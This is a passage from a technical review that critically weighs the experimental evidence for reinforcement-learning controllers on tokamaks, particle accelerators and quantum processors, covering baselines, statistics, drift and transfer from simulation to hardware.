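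### HL-3: a test at higher current

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model*, fitted a model to 832 shots from HL-3, a tokamak in China. Their policy commands 17 coil voltages 1,000 times a second, so the model has to stay accurate over hundreds of steps. They gave the model recorded states early in training and gradually replaced them with its own predictions, so it learned to recover from its own errors. They tested the model on 70 shots, mostly the newest.

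They also tested the model on an operating regime absent from its training data. A model fitted to plasmas of 300 to 600 kA underestimated the current in a 700 kA shot by 152.6 kA, although it still predicted the plasma's shape acceptably. Adding two to four 700 kA shots to the training data cut the current error by 90%, and adding six brought it close to the error with all 67 available shots. An operator can learn from this test that the model's current predictions fail outside its training data, and roughly how many shots would correct them.

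The policy controlled six shots in two campaigns. In the first, it had control for 100 milliseconds in each of three shots, and the plasma often disrupted after control returned to PID. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the vertical control system, which was still under development. In the second, with that system working routinely, the same policy had control for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds, and none of the plasmas disrupted. About 6,000 shot numbers separate the two campaigns, so this is some evidence that the policy can tolerate drift in the machine, which was a concern for Sonker's team.

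In shot 12777, Wu and colleagues froze the voltages for 30 milliseconds after the policy's window. The plasma began to oscillate, which is good evidence that the policy's feedback had been keeping it steady. They made no similar comparison with PID. In the longest run, the plasma's horizontal and vertical positions settled away from their targets. Wu and colleagues still describe the policy's precision there as similar to PID's, but they don't give figures for both.

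The team also fed the voltages from two live runs back into the model and compared its predictions with the measurements. The policy had chosen these voltages, so the comparison tests the model on the actions a policy might use to exploit it. In shot 6698, where the team had lowered the target for the plasma's triangularity (how D-shaped it is) by 0.2, triangularity moved towards the new target in both the real plasma and the model. Longer replays would be more informative, since an error has little time to build up in 100 milliseconds.

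### Avoiding tears with a learned warning score

A tearing instability breaks the plasma's nested magnetic surfaces and often leads to a disruption. Calculating when one will start takes far too long to do during a shot. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for DIII-D using a network as the simulator. The network predicts what the normalised pressure and a "tearability" score T (between 0 and 1) will be 25 milliseconds later. The reward equals the pressure if T is below a chosen limit k, and k − T otherwise. The policy sets the total beam power and the triangularity of the upper part of the plasma.

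| DIII-D shot | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Tear at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, k = 0.2 | Tear at 5.5 s, disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193281 | Policy, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193282 | Policy, with added radio-frequency heating | Lost control of plasma current at 3.1 s, later disrupted |

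Shot 193277 failed because the training ignored an operating limit, not because of the learned model, which predicted the failure 300 milliseconds ahead. The policy called for less beam power, but operators had set a minimum to keep the plasma in H-mode. Even an accurate model does not prevent such failures if the training allows actions that the machine does not. Seo and colleagues attribute the loss of current control in shot 193282 to a cause outside the policy. They count the shot as evidence of robustness because the tearability fell again after a brief rise.

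That tearability came from the model the policy had trained in, as did the curves shown for the other shots and the scores in a test on 1,000 randomly chosen plasma states, where the policy lowered the score in 98.6% of the unstable cases. These results show that training succeeded, but not that the plasma was safer. The physical evidence for greater safety is that two plasmas lasted to the planned end in conditions where most earlier shots in the session had disrupted. As in the EXL-50U comparison, the conventional shots came first, so changes in the machine could explain part of the difference.

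The score also does not work as a probability. In shot 193281 it stayed around 0.7 from 3.5 seconds onwards, and no disruptive tear followed. If 0.7 meant a 70% chance of a tear in each 25-millisecond interval, and the intervals were independent, the chance of going a quarter of a second without a tear would be about six in a million. The score may still rank dangerous states above safe ones, which is enough to steer a policy, but a limit of 0.5 does not translate into a failure rate.

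### Predictions made before the shot

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, dealt with the end of a shot, when operators reduce the plasma's current and energy and can easily cause a disruption. Their model keeps a physical skeleton. The stored energy W changes according to

dW/dt = −W/τ + heating − radiation

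where τ measures how well the plasma holds its energy. A standard type of formula with fitted coefficients gives τ, and a neural network may adjust the result by at most 25% either way. This structure let the team manage with 311 training shots and 131 validation shots. Only five shots in the data came close to the high-pressure plasmas they wanted to shut down, and none of those had a complete ramp-down.

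Reinforcement learning here produced a schedule for the plasma's current, shape and beam power. Engineers programmed the schedule in advance, and TCV's conventional controllers carried it out. The experiment had nine shots, two of which went to fixing an old software fault. In shot 81751 the plasma escaped vertically. The gap between the plasma and the inner wall had strayed slightly from the plan, and the vertical growth rate rose about tenfold. The team added random gap errors to the training and changed the schedule. Shot 82875 later had similar gap errors without the rise in growth rate, which makes the two shots a good matched comparison.

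For the last two shots, the team raised the current from 140 to 170 kA, a level at which they had no ramp-down data, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Shot 82878 stayed largely within the predicted range. Shot 82877 deviated more after a heating beam failed and a tearing instability appeared, neither of which the model covered, but both plasmas ended safely. Predictions made in advance are stronger evidence than a replay, because nobody can adjust the model or select the best match after seeing the result. Two shots at 20% higher current support only a small step beyond the data.

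The plasmas ended with significantly less energy than those in five earlier high-performance shots (p = 0.0025). The reduction in current was also significant (p = 0.024), but not when the team included the two debugging shots (p = 0.12). Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and the machine drifts. They also note that the learned schedules were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones.

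## What evidence comes from learned controllers on particle accelerators?

Accelerator teams can count a learned controller's successes over repeated trials, which tokamak experiments rarely allowed. Most learned controllers on accelerators do tuning, which ends after a few tens of steps. An attempt takes minutes, so many fit into one shift, and each can start from a different point. If a step makes the beam worse, someone can usually restore the old settings in a few seconds.

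Fast feedback is a separate case, because a bad policy can lose the beam before anybody could react.

### Three hundred simulated trials and 22 real ones

ARES is a linear electron accelerator at DESY in Hamburg. In one section, operators use three focusing magnets and two steering magnets to set the beam's position and size on a screen. Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, trained a policy for this job in Cheetah, a fast beam simulator, and ran it on ARES without further training. Kaiser, Xu and colleagues (2024) published a journal version, *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning*.

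For each training episode, the program drew a new target, a new incoming beam and new misalignments of the magnets and screen. The ranges were wider than those the team expected on ARES. The misalignments and the incoming beam are hard to measure during a run, so the policy had to learn to work without knowing them.

The team compared the learned controller mainly with Bayesian optimisation, which starts every job with no prior information about the machine. It fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and tries the setting where the model predicts the most improvement. The team also simulated random search and Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of trial settings towards better results. The error below is the average over the beam's horizontal and vertical position and size, and the screen's resolution is about 20 µm.

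| Method | Median error, 300 simulated trials (µm) | Reached 20 µm | Median error, 22 ARES trials (µm) | Reached 20 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 4 | 88% | 24 | 41% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 45 | 12% | 44 | 10% |
| Nelder–Mead | 270 | 0.3% | not run | – |
| Random search | 460 | 0% | not run | – |

The policy beat Bayesian optimisation in 96% of the simulated trials but in only 13 of the 22 real ones. If the two methods were equally good, the policy would still win 13 or more of 22 trials about a quarter of the time, so the win count is weak evidence that it is better. The median errors favour the policy more clearly.

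Kaiser and colleagues write that Bayesian optimisation performed almost identically in simulation and on the machine, while the policy got worse, perhaps because it had overfitted to the simulator. That comparison is not like for like, because before each day of real measurements the team aligned the beam with the centres of the focusing magnets, mainly so that the first moves of Bayesian optimisation would not throw it off the screen. When they added this alignment and the limited screen size to the simulation, the median error of Bayesian optimisation was 23 µm. Its error was therefore also about twice as large on the real machine, although it had half as many steps there.

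The alignment helped Bayesian optimisation more than it helped the policy. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that without it, the real errors would have been 5 to 33% larger for the policy and 12 to 121% larger for Bayesian optimisation.

Several earlier policies did very well in simulation and sometimes failed completely on ARES. The 22 trials therefore tested a policy that came after a series of rejected ones, and they don't show that the next policy trained in the same way would work. The team ran the trials under a good range of conditions, on nine days spread over 82, usually with the machine as the previous experiment had left it, and with bunch charges that varied more than tenfold. This variation helps show whether the policy copes with different conditions, but it weakens the comparison between methods unless the team tested both on each target under the same conditions. Kaiser and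 colleagues don't describe the order of the runs.

When the researchers returned the magnets to the best settings that Bayesian optimisation had found, the beam error differed from its earlier value by a median of 11 µm and at most 42 µm, which gives an idea of how repeatable the machine is. The 20 µm difference between the two methods' medians is not large compared with this variation.

Neither method ever ended with a worse beam than it started with. But the policy occasionally began to oscillate around the target, as did policies trained with other random seeds, and the team could not identify the cause. Because the fault recurred across seeds, it probably comes from the training set-up rather than from one particular network.

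### When one method gets less beam time

On ARES, the learned policy outperformed Bayesian optimisation with fewer steps per trial (50 versus 75), so the difference in steps cannot explain its lead.

In an earlier study on the same machine, by Kaiser, Stein and Eichler in 2022, the shortage of beam time instead favored the learned policy. Anzalone notes that the policy reached a smaller median error than Nelder–Mead, which had fewer steps because beam time was limited. In simulation, Nelder–Mead had matched the policy's final error but needed about ten times as many steps. The live result therefore supports the claim that the policy is faster, but not that it finds better settings.

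The 2023 simulations capped Nelder–Mead at 150 steps, and it finished with an error of 270 µm, against the policy's 4 µm. The cap may not fully explain the gap, because Nelder–Mead had usually stopped making real progress by about step 30. Still, the same group found Nelder–Mead equal to the policy in one simulated comparison and far behind it in another, so its ranking depends heavily on the set-up. Kaiser and colleagues plot error against steps for their simulations, which is more useful than a single final figure because readers can compare the methods at any number of steps.

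Human operators are a different kind of baseline because they normally work until they are satisfied. In the 2022 ARES study, according to Anzalone, two experienced operators ended with a slightly smaller error than the policy but took about ten times as long. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (Awal, Hetzel and colleagues, 2024) compared a policy with an operator on the same set of steering tasks at COSY, a storage ring in Jülich, Germany. They reached similar accuracy, but the policy took about 17 minutes and the operator about an hour.

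The COSY policy controls 11 magnets in the last section of the beam line that feeds the ring. Training in simulation varied the shape, angle and offset of the incoming beam, the magnets' strengths and starting values, and errors in their readings. It also varied the number of clusters in the beam, because the cyclotron that supplies COSY sometimes delivers several. The policy receives the newest observation and the seven before it, so it can infer conditions it cannot measure from the beam's response.

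Live tasks lasted 16 steps of 6 seconds each. Across targets at the centre and edge of the screen, with target beam widths of 2 to 5 mm, the average error was 0.19 mm in position and 0.7 mm in width. No beam was lost on the way to the targets. Width is harder to control, partly because the camera's readings of it are noisy.

The test against the operator used only the steering magnets, so it covered the beam's position but not its width. The task was to place a spot on a screen, which the policy had trained for but which is unusual for a COSY operator, who normally adjusts the magnets to get as much beam as possible into the ring. Awal and colleagues report no comparison of how much beam the policy and the operator got into the ring. They also don't report how much time separated the two sets of attempts, although they name drift in the cyclotron's magnetic field as a main difficulty of the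 task.

Early COSY policies learned to match the target spot while losing much of the beam on the way. A test that measured only the spot would have missed this problem. The team then changed the reward so that the policy also had to keep the beam.

Awal and colleagues also trained versions of the agent that each lacked one ingredient and compared them on five steering tasks. Performance fell most without randomisation and less without measurement noise. The test would be stronger with several agents per version, but it addresses the value of randomisation more directly than most of the tokamak studies, which used it but rarely tested what happened without it.

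### Deliberate faults, mostly in simulation

A bad step during tuning does little harm, so tuning is a good place to test a policy against faults. Kaiser and colleagues ran such tests for ARES, but only in the simulator. Each method had 80 steps, and the figures are average final errors in µm.

| Simulated disturbance | Policy | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 73 |
| Incoming beam changes suddenly at step 40 | 18 | 350 |
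| Incoming beam changes steadily | 80 | 250 |
| One focusing magnet dead from the start | 40 | 45 |
| The same magnet dies at step 40 | 16 | 50 |

Training included no dead magnets, so the policy's recovery is useful evidence that it can tolerate faults it wasn't trained on. The results with a changing beam are a weaker comparison, because ordinary Bayesian optimisation assumes that the machine stays the same throughout a run. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that some versions can follow a drift, but they didn't test one.

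They also assumed that the dead magnet correctly reports a strength of zero. A dead magnet that still reports the strength it should have would be a harder test, just as a sensor that fails during a shot is harder to handle than one operators already know is broken. Switching off a magnet on the real ARES for a few trials would have taken little effort.

One kind of fault did occur on the real machine, where the policy received a false measurement when the beam missed the screen. The policy could usually bring the beam back within a few steps, although it had trained only on correct measurements. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the policy makes an educated guess from the magnet settings.

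### A tuning policy in daily use

The Proton Synchrotron at CERN prepares beams for the Large Hadron Collider, in part by splitting each bunch of protons into three equal bunches. The split uses three radio-frequency systems whose relative timing and voltage must be set precisely. Operators used to adjust these settings by hand, and the numerical optimisers tried earlier converged too slowly. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026) describes a learned replacement that CERN has used since 2023.

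The system corrects two phases and one voltage. Wulff and Lasheen simulated about 60,000 combinations of these settings in advance and trained the system on the stored results. Training episodes started with phase errors of up to 10 degrees and voltage errors of up to 5%, and the program added timing shifts of up to 6 nanoseconds and noise measured on the real machine. It did not vary the condition of the bunches arriving from the previous accelerator, and the simulations left out the forces that depend on beam intensity.

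In 50 simulated test episodes, the agent that corrects the phases succeeded every time, in 3.6 steps on average, but it was unreliable on the real machine. Its only input is the final shape of the bunches, and it performed poorly when the starting phases were far off, because those errors show up earlier in the splitting. A separate network that estimates the errors from the whole splitting process was accurate to within a tenth of a degree in simulation but off by whole degrees on the real beam. Neither worked alone on the machine, but the combination did when the network made a rough correction first and the agents refined it.

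Another fault appeared during operation. The agent that corrects the voltage sometimes settled on poor settings, probably because the measured bunch lengths disagreed with the simulation at some beam intensities. The team retrained it to use only the bunch intensities. The controller that has run fully automatically since March 2025 was therefore corrected using experience from the real machine.

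Wulff and Lasheen tested that controller by changing the beam intensity and deliberately introducing errors in the phases and voltage. Each time, it restored the beam within a few steps without intervention. In one trial of the earlier version, the voltage started 7.5% too high, beyond the 5% used in training, and the system still recovered. These are good tests of tolerance because the size of each error is known. But Wulff and Lasheen don't report the total number of live trials, so the live success rate can't be compared with the 50 out of 50 in simulation.

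They also show three months of normal operation, in which most measurements were well within specification and corrections took fewer than ten steps. This is the longest live record discussed so far for any policy on an accelerator or tokamak. During this period, the operators adjusted the quality thresholds, mostly making them stricter, and sometimes switched the controller off. Comparing the beam with the controller on and off would have helped show how much it contributes, provided that the reasons for switching it off did not also affect the beam.

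The evidence comparing the learned controller with manual tuning is much weaker. Wulff and Lasheen write that it matched or beat manual adjustment in the first live tests in 2022, but they give no timed comparison on the same errors. Before those tests, they had estimated from simulation that it would be at least twice as fast as an operator. They also concede that new beam measurements may now make a simpler classical controller possible, and that it may be preferable because a learned one needs retraining when the operating scheme changes.

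### Learning on a live cyclotron

In April and May 2025, the company Transmutex and the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland trained a policy directly on the institute's Injector 2 accelerator. Injector 2 is a cyclotron, which accelerates protons along a widening spiral, and it feeds a larger cyclotron. Transmutex wants to use such machines to drive nuclear reactors. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Cyclotron Tuning* (Haj Tahar, 2026) describes the experiment as a two-week campaign under strict safety constraints. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 days of experiments and one day of preparation.

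The main constraint was to train at a beam current of 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the current at which operators set up the machine, so that a badly steered beam would do little damage. The team also manually scanned the range of the most powerful controls beforehand and added an interlock that intervened if beam losses rose too far or the signals became unreliable. The interlock first returned the policy to its last good settings and, if that failed, took control away from it.

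The policy set 14 currents and voltages, taking one step every 10 seconds. The team trained it from scratch for each of five operating modes, which differ in how many turns the protons make before they leave the machine.

| Turns | Starting point for training | Steps to converge (hours) | Interlocks, total | Interlocks after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Random weights | 535 (4.0) | 21 | 3 |
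| 73 | Pretrained on archive data | 291 (2.3) | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | Policy for 73 turns | 1,117 (5.8) | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | Random weights | 114 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Random weights | 217 (2.1) | 4 | 1 |

The policy for 73 turns did not transfer to 74, where training took longest and caused the most interlocks. Haj Tahar and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because the conventional correction is valid only near one operating point. That correction uses a measured response matrix, a table of how the beam reacts to each control. The learned policy was also valid only near one operating point, and it needed hours of training at each. The team measured the response matrices but reports no run in which a controller used them, which would have been the natural baseline.

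The team trained a network on 63 days of archive data to imitate the cyclotron, and it explained 99% of the variation in held-out data. Pretraining the controller on this network helped at 73 turns and hurt at 89, with one run for each variant. The team attributes the failure at 89 turns to the machine behaving too differently from the archive. However, the archive included months of operation with the same two accelerating cavities, so the cause may lie elsewhere. As with the learned tokamak simulators, accurate prediction did not guarantee a useful training environment.

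Operators took much less time than the training. They changed from one mode to the next in 9 or 10 minutes, except at 89 turns, which took 47 minutes. But the two jobs differ, because the operators optimised the beam at full current, while the policy learned to restore reference values at 1% of that current. The references apparently came from the operators' set-up that morning. Haj Tahar and colleagues say the main result is how the policies behaved after training, and that they were not trying to replace operators in setting up the machine.

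The frozen policies controlled the cyclotron overnight in three modes, for about 12 hours at a time, with small random disturbances to the settings. No interlocks occurred. The result would be more informative with a comparison night on which the settings stayed fixed, because a cyclotron left alone at low current might also have run all night without an interlock.

The team then raised the current in steps from 50 to 800 microamperes, 40 times the training value, and disturbed the settings at each level. The policy restored the beam in one to five steps every time, and at 300 microamperes it cut the losses from 95 to 0.3 nanoamperes. Haj Tahar and colleagues report that this happened without interlocks, but above 300 microamperes some of the random disturbances triggered interlocks before the policy could act. The team then narrowed the control ranges and reduced the step size. The evidence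 therefore covers one attempt per level, from starting points the team had deliberately made milder. It shows that the policy can work at these currents but gives little indication of how large a disturbance it tolerates there.

### Policies that go out of date

Accelerators drift, so a policy that once worked may later fail. Anzalone describes policies for the electron line of AWAKE, an experiment at CERN, that converged in a handful of steps when new. Tested weeks or months later, they needed more steps or failed to converge, because the same magnet settings now produced a different beam. Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, cite such drift as the reason few machine-learning systems are deployed on accelerators and even fewer stay in use.

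Overnight runs at the Paul Scherrer Institute suggest that a learned controller's performance can decline within hours. In the 74-turn mode, beam losses rose gradually during the night, and half an hour of retraining the next day brought them back down. Losses stayed low in the other two modes, where the team had set a stricter standard for when the policy could stop adjusting. The rise at 74 turns may therefore be due more to a standard that was too easy to meet than to the policy becoming outdated.

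A test on the day of training therefore cannot show how long a policy will last.

### Microsecond feedback at KARA

In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) trained a policy directly on the beam at the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe. When new particles enter the ring, the injection magnets knock the stored beam sideways, making it oscillate around its path. On every turn, the policy uses the beam's last eight positions to apply a small corrective kick.

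The experimenters limited each training episode to 2,048 turns, less than a millisecond, so that a bad policy had too little time to lose the beam. An untrained network did make the oscillation worse. After each episode, a computer in the control room updated the network and sent it back to the ring. A hundred episodes used 0.076 seconds of beam, but the whole process took more than four minutes because it included waiting for the injection magnets and moving data.

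The baseline was the standard filter in commercial feedback systems. It computes each kick as a weighted sum of recent positions, with weights that engineers usually choose by hand. Every trained policy damped the oscillation faster than the filter, across three reward definitions and several network sizes, although Scomparin and colleagues call the performance only "comparable" in their abstract.

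Here too the two sides had unequal preparation. The policies had just trained on the same disturbance used in the test, under that day's beam conditions, while the paper describes no similar effort to retune the filter. The filter's performance also varied with the beam current, which falls naturally as the ring loses particles. The hardware can switch off the network's nonlinear part, which turns the network into an ordinary filter. The experimenters could have trained that filter in the same way and compared it with the full network, to separate the benefit of a neural network from the benefit of fresh tuning.

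Scomparin and colleagues concluded that their agent is robust to changes in beam current, but their experiment shows only that the training procedure works across the range they tested. They trained a new policy at each current as the beam current fell by 20%, and the final policies performed almost equally well. To show that a single policy can handle this drift, they would have had to freeze one trained at the highest current and run it at the lowest.

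One accelerator experiment checked its learned policy with a beam monitor elsewhere in the ring that the policy did not use, which is a better check than most in this field. The reward stopped improving after about 50 episodes, but this monitor showed that the damping was still getting faster around episode 100. Noise in the policy's own monitor had hidden the improvement. An independent sensor can also reveal a policy that performs well only according to the instrument it trained with. The tokamak teams could not easily check for this when the same magnetic probes supplied the data for both control and scoring.

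## What evidence comes from quantum devices, where the policy can train on the apparatus?

Quantum devices mostly remove the concern that led the KARA team to keep training episodes under a millisecond, because a failed attempt can usually just be repeated. Attempts are also quick. Reuer and colleagues ran up to 10,000 a second, while the TCV tokamak would need almost three years to run 10,000 at its 2024 rate.

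Accurate simulators of quantum processors are also hard to build. Baum, Amico and colleagues (2021) give some of the reasons in *Experimental Deep Reinforcement Learning for Error-Robust Gateset Design on a Superconducting Quantum Computer*. Control signals become distorted on the way to the chip, neighbouring qubits disturb one another, and some effects are unknown or come and go. Even small simplifications in the model usually make a numerically optimised control fail badly on the hardware.

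A policy that trains on the device it will control has no sim-to-real gap when training ends. But a quantum device, like an accelerator, then drifts, as its control electronics warm or cool and microscopic defects in its chip shift. Evidence for such a policy should include how much the device changed between training and the test.

### Resetting a qubit

Reuer's team at ETH Zurich ran its reset policy on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The network accounts for only 48 of the 451 nanoseconds of delay before a corrective pulse, because it processes the signal while the signal is still arriving. More than half of the delay comes from converting signals between analogue and digital form.

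For each training step, the chip recorded 1,000 measurements with the actions that followed them, and a PC used this batch to update the network. Each step took about a second, mostly spent moving data. After 100 steps and fewer than 30,000 attempts, the error had fallen from about 50% to about 0.2%. The whole process took three minutes.

The team then measured each error rate on about 180,000 further attempts. An error rate of 0.18% means about 320 failures, so chance alone makes the rate uncertain by only about 6% of its value. None of the tokamak or accelerator experiments counted failures so precisely. However, the team had to infer the error from a curve fitted to the distribution of signals, because a single readout misidentifies the qubit's state about 2% of the time, ten times more often than the policy fails.

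The baseline was a simple rule that compares the measured signal with two thresholds. The team started with a strong readout signal because this rule is close to optimal there, and the policy matched it. Training on the device can therefore find a near-optimal rule in minutes, but the simple rule would have done just as well. Reuer and colleagues attribute the remaining error mostly to the qubit heating up again before the final check, but they estimate that effect at 0.07%, less than half of the 0.18%.

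Weakening the readout signal raised the misidentification rate from 2% to 14%. With this weaker signal, a policy that also received the two previous measurements needed fewer rounds than the threshold rule to reach the same error. In another test, the qubit could also start in a third energy level, and a policy with an extra action for that level reached an error of about 0.2% in two rounds.

As at KARA, the team trained new policies for the new conditions, so these tests give little evidence of whether one fixed policy tolerates a change. Reuer and colleagues mention drift only as a problem that quick retraining can handle.

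### Pulses left unchanged for weeks

Baum's team at the company Q-CTRL trained a policy on IBM quantum computers over the internet. The policy's task was to design gates, the basic operations of a quantum computer, which on these machines are shaped microwave pulses. It built each pulse one segment at a time, using measurements of the state reached so far to choose the next segment. Training took between half an hour and an hour, of which the experiments typically took less than a minute.

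After training, the team kept the finished pulse and no longer needed the policy. The robustness claim therefore applies to a fixed waveform, which cannot respond to changes.

The baseline was IBM's own gate, a 36-nanosecond pulse that IBM recalibrated every day. A learned pulse of 28.4 nanoseconds had an error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ per gate, about 25% lower than the default. Another, of 12.4 nanoseconds, performed about as well as the default in a third of the time. The team reran both learned pulses unchanged over up to two weeks, and both kept up with the recalibrated default. Their performance varied from day to day with the qubit's relaxation time, which is how long the qubit holds its excited state and which no pulse shape can improve.

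This comparison is demanding because only the default pulse was recalibrated, but it doesn't show how much the device drifted. Baum and colleagues note that the default pulse's amplitude could vary by several percent between calibrations, and in earlier experiments they found that default gates could change substantially about 12 hours after calibration. If the hardware needed those amplitude corrections, a fixed pulse should have become less accurate. An amplitude error of ε adds about 0.4ε² to this gate's error, so a 3% amplitude error would double it by adding roughly 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. Either the learned pulses tolerate such errors unusually well, or the device changed less than the daily recalibrations suggest. Running the first day's default pulse alongside the learned ones would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

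The team suggests that the policy may have found robust pulses because the hardware varied during training. An hour of training includes little of the drift that builds up over two weeks, so this explanation seems incomplete.

The learned pulse for a two-qubit gate initially reduced error by a factor of up to 2.4 compared with the default, and its error was still about half the default's 25 days later. Those figures come from applying the gate many times in a row, which is also how the training reward measured accuracy. In a more independent test, which mixes the gate into random sequences of other operations, the improvement was between 25% and 70%, depending on the machine and the day.

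Baum and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, a general-purpose search method that needs no neural network. It did about as well as reinforcement learning for the two-qubit gate. For the single-qubit gate it produced a pulse with 2.1 times less error than the default, a larger gain than the learned pulse's. The team says this may be because the experiments ran on different machines, although the captions name the same IBM machine for both. They report no ageing test of the annealed pulses, so the learned pulses' stability over weeks may come from optimising on the device and have little to do with reinforcement learning.

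### Learning from detected errors

In Google's experiment, learning continues so that the control settings can follow the drift. The preprint of *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* appeared in November 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in July 2026.

Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical qubits and checks groups of them about every microsecond. When a check gives an unexpected result, the system records a detection event, and a program called a decoder uses the pattern of events to work out which errors occurred. The main measure of performance is the logical error rate, which is how often the protected information is corrupted despite the corrections. A code's distance measures its strength, and a code of distance 5 can correct any two errors.

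The learning program uses the rate of detection events as its reward. It cannot use the logical error rate, because nobody knows what the logical state should be during a real computation. In a simple model of the code with distance d, a small percentage change in detection events changes the logical error rate by a percentage (d + 1)/2 times as large. At distance 5, removing 1% of the detection events should remove about 3% of the logical errors. Google's team perturbed the settings on the real processor and found that this relation held well for small changes.

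In each round of learning, or epoch, the program draws 40 slightly different sets of control settings, runs each for about 100,000 cycles of error correction, and shifts its settings towards those that produced fewer detection events. Detection events could also become rarer if the checks got worse at detecting errors, but the team ruled this out by measuring the logical error rate separately every five epochs.

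The first test used a processor that experts had already tuned, sometimes for days. In five runs on each of two types of code, learning reduced the logical error rate by about 20%. The comparison is good because every evaluation also retested the starting settings, which kept the processor's drift from favouring either those or the learned settings.

The best result, at distance 7, was 7.72 × 10⁻⁴ errors per cycle, about one in 1,300 and roughly half of Google's previous best. Much of that gain came from a better decoder, which nearly halved the rate from the 1.42 × 10⁻³ that a standard decoder gave on data from the same learned settings.

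The distance-7 settings also reduced the error outside their training conditions. Training used 25-cycle runs with one kind of logical state, but the error fell in runs of 10 to 150 cycles, with a second kind of state, and in smaller codes within the same grid of qubits.

### Drift added on purpose

In the drift experiment, Google's team changed several control settings during a run, including the strength of the coupling between two qubits and the amplitude and frequency of microwave pulses. Some settings changed in a single step, some rose and fell smoothly, and some switched on and off. The learning program was controlling 924 parameters at the time.

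The team compared the learned settings, the starting settings with the added drift, and the starting settings without it. They divided by the results of the third set, which removed the effect of natural drift. This is the most carefully controlled perturbation test among the live experiments described so far.

| Google's test | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after expert tuning | Processor | Logical error rate about 20% lower |
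| Added drift | Processor | 24% lower than with fixed settings, and 2.4 times steadier |
| Added drift, decoder also adjusted | Processor data, decoder adjusted afterwards | 31% lower and 3.5 times steadier |
| Start from scrambled settings | Processor | Back to expert level after about 1,000 epochs |
| Learning during one long computation, distance 3 | Simulation | Better than fixed settings if the drift is slow enough |
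| Codes up to distance 15, with 38,670 parameters | Simulation | Learning speed does not depend on size |

"Steadier" refers to the standard deviation of the logical error rate over the run. The abstract's figure of 3.5 includes a decoder that the team retrained on saved data after the experiment. The decoder's training also relied on the logical error rate, which would not be available in a real computation. The live result for the control settings is 2.4.

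Even that figure depends on how much drift the team chose to add, since larger changes would have made the fixed settings look worse. The program could in principle cancel the added drift completely, because that drift affected only settings the program could adjust. Natural drift includes changes that no control setting can undo, and the benefit against it was smaller. Learning reduced slow fluctuations in the logical error rate by about 4 decibels, a factor of about 1.6. PostQuantum's *Reinforcement Learning Quantum Error Correction* (2026), a consultant's commentary, notes that the first preprint had claimed 6 decibels.

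### How fast the learning can follow

After a sudden change in one pulse's amplitude, the learned settings took about 130 epochs to recover. An epoch currently lasts 1 to 10 minutes, so recovery takes about 2 to 22 hours. Most of that time is overhead, because the 40 trials in an epoch need only about 4 seconds of error correction. Without the overhead, recovery would take about 9 minutes. Sivak and Klimov (2026), two of the Google researchers, write in *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors* that faster communication between the learning program and the processor is still needed.

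A nine-minute response would be roughly ten thousand times too slow to follow some changes in superconducting qubits. Berritta, Benestad and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time adaptive tracking of fluctuating relaxation rates in superconducting qubits*, followed two qubits with a method that estimates the relaxation time in about 11 milliseconds, where the usual method took about a second. They recorded the relaxation time changing almost tenfold within tens of milliseconds. Earlier measurements had put such changes at minutes or hours, partly because slower methods average over fast changes. Google's team agrees that the hardware itself has to deal with drift this fast.

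Tests that compare one day with another, such as those of Baum's team, can also miss these fast changes. A benchmark averages over any fluctuation shorter than its own duration, so two days can give similar averages even if the qubit was briefly much worse during a run.

### One long computation exists only in simulation

Sivak and Klimov write that they "found a way to tune the instruments while the music plays". But each run of error correction on the processor typically lasted 25 cycles, or about 25 microseconds, and the next began from a freshly prepared state. A useful quantum computation may have to run for days on the same state.

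Most of the settings the program tries are slightly worse than its best estimate, and in a long computation each of them would damage the state. Google's team calculated all its hardware results from the average learned settings, so the results don't include that damage.

The team studied this case in a simulation of a small code with one adjustable parameter per gate, where all the ideal values rose and fell together at the same frequency. Learning beat fixed settings, even after counting the performance lost to the trials, when a full cycle of drift took longer than about 150 epochs. That is about four and a half minutes at the simulation's 1.8 seconds of error correction per epoch, and between 2.5 and 25 hours at the epoch lengths of the present hardware set-up.

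The result also depends on how widely the program explores. In an example with slower drift, too much exploration spoiled the computation and too little let the settings lag behind the drift. An operator would have to choose the amount of exploration in advance, possibly without knowing how fast the device will drift.

The simulation of larger codes supports the claim that learning does not slow down as the processor grows, because each check depends only on nearby gates. PostQuantum points out that the simulation omits drift that affects many qubits together and crosstalk (unwanted influence of one control signal on other qubits), either of which would weaken the assumption that effects stay local.

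### Varying the drift in simulation

Researchers can rarely change one physical property of a qubit by a known amount on hardware, but they can in simulation. Two studies used simulation to compare learned controls with conventional ones.

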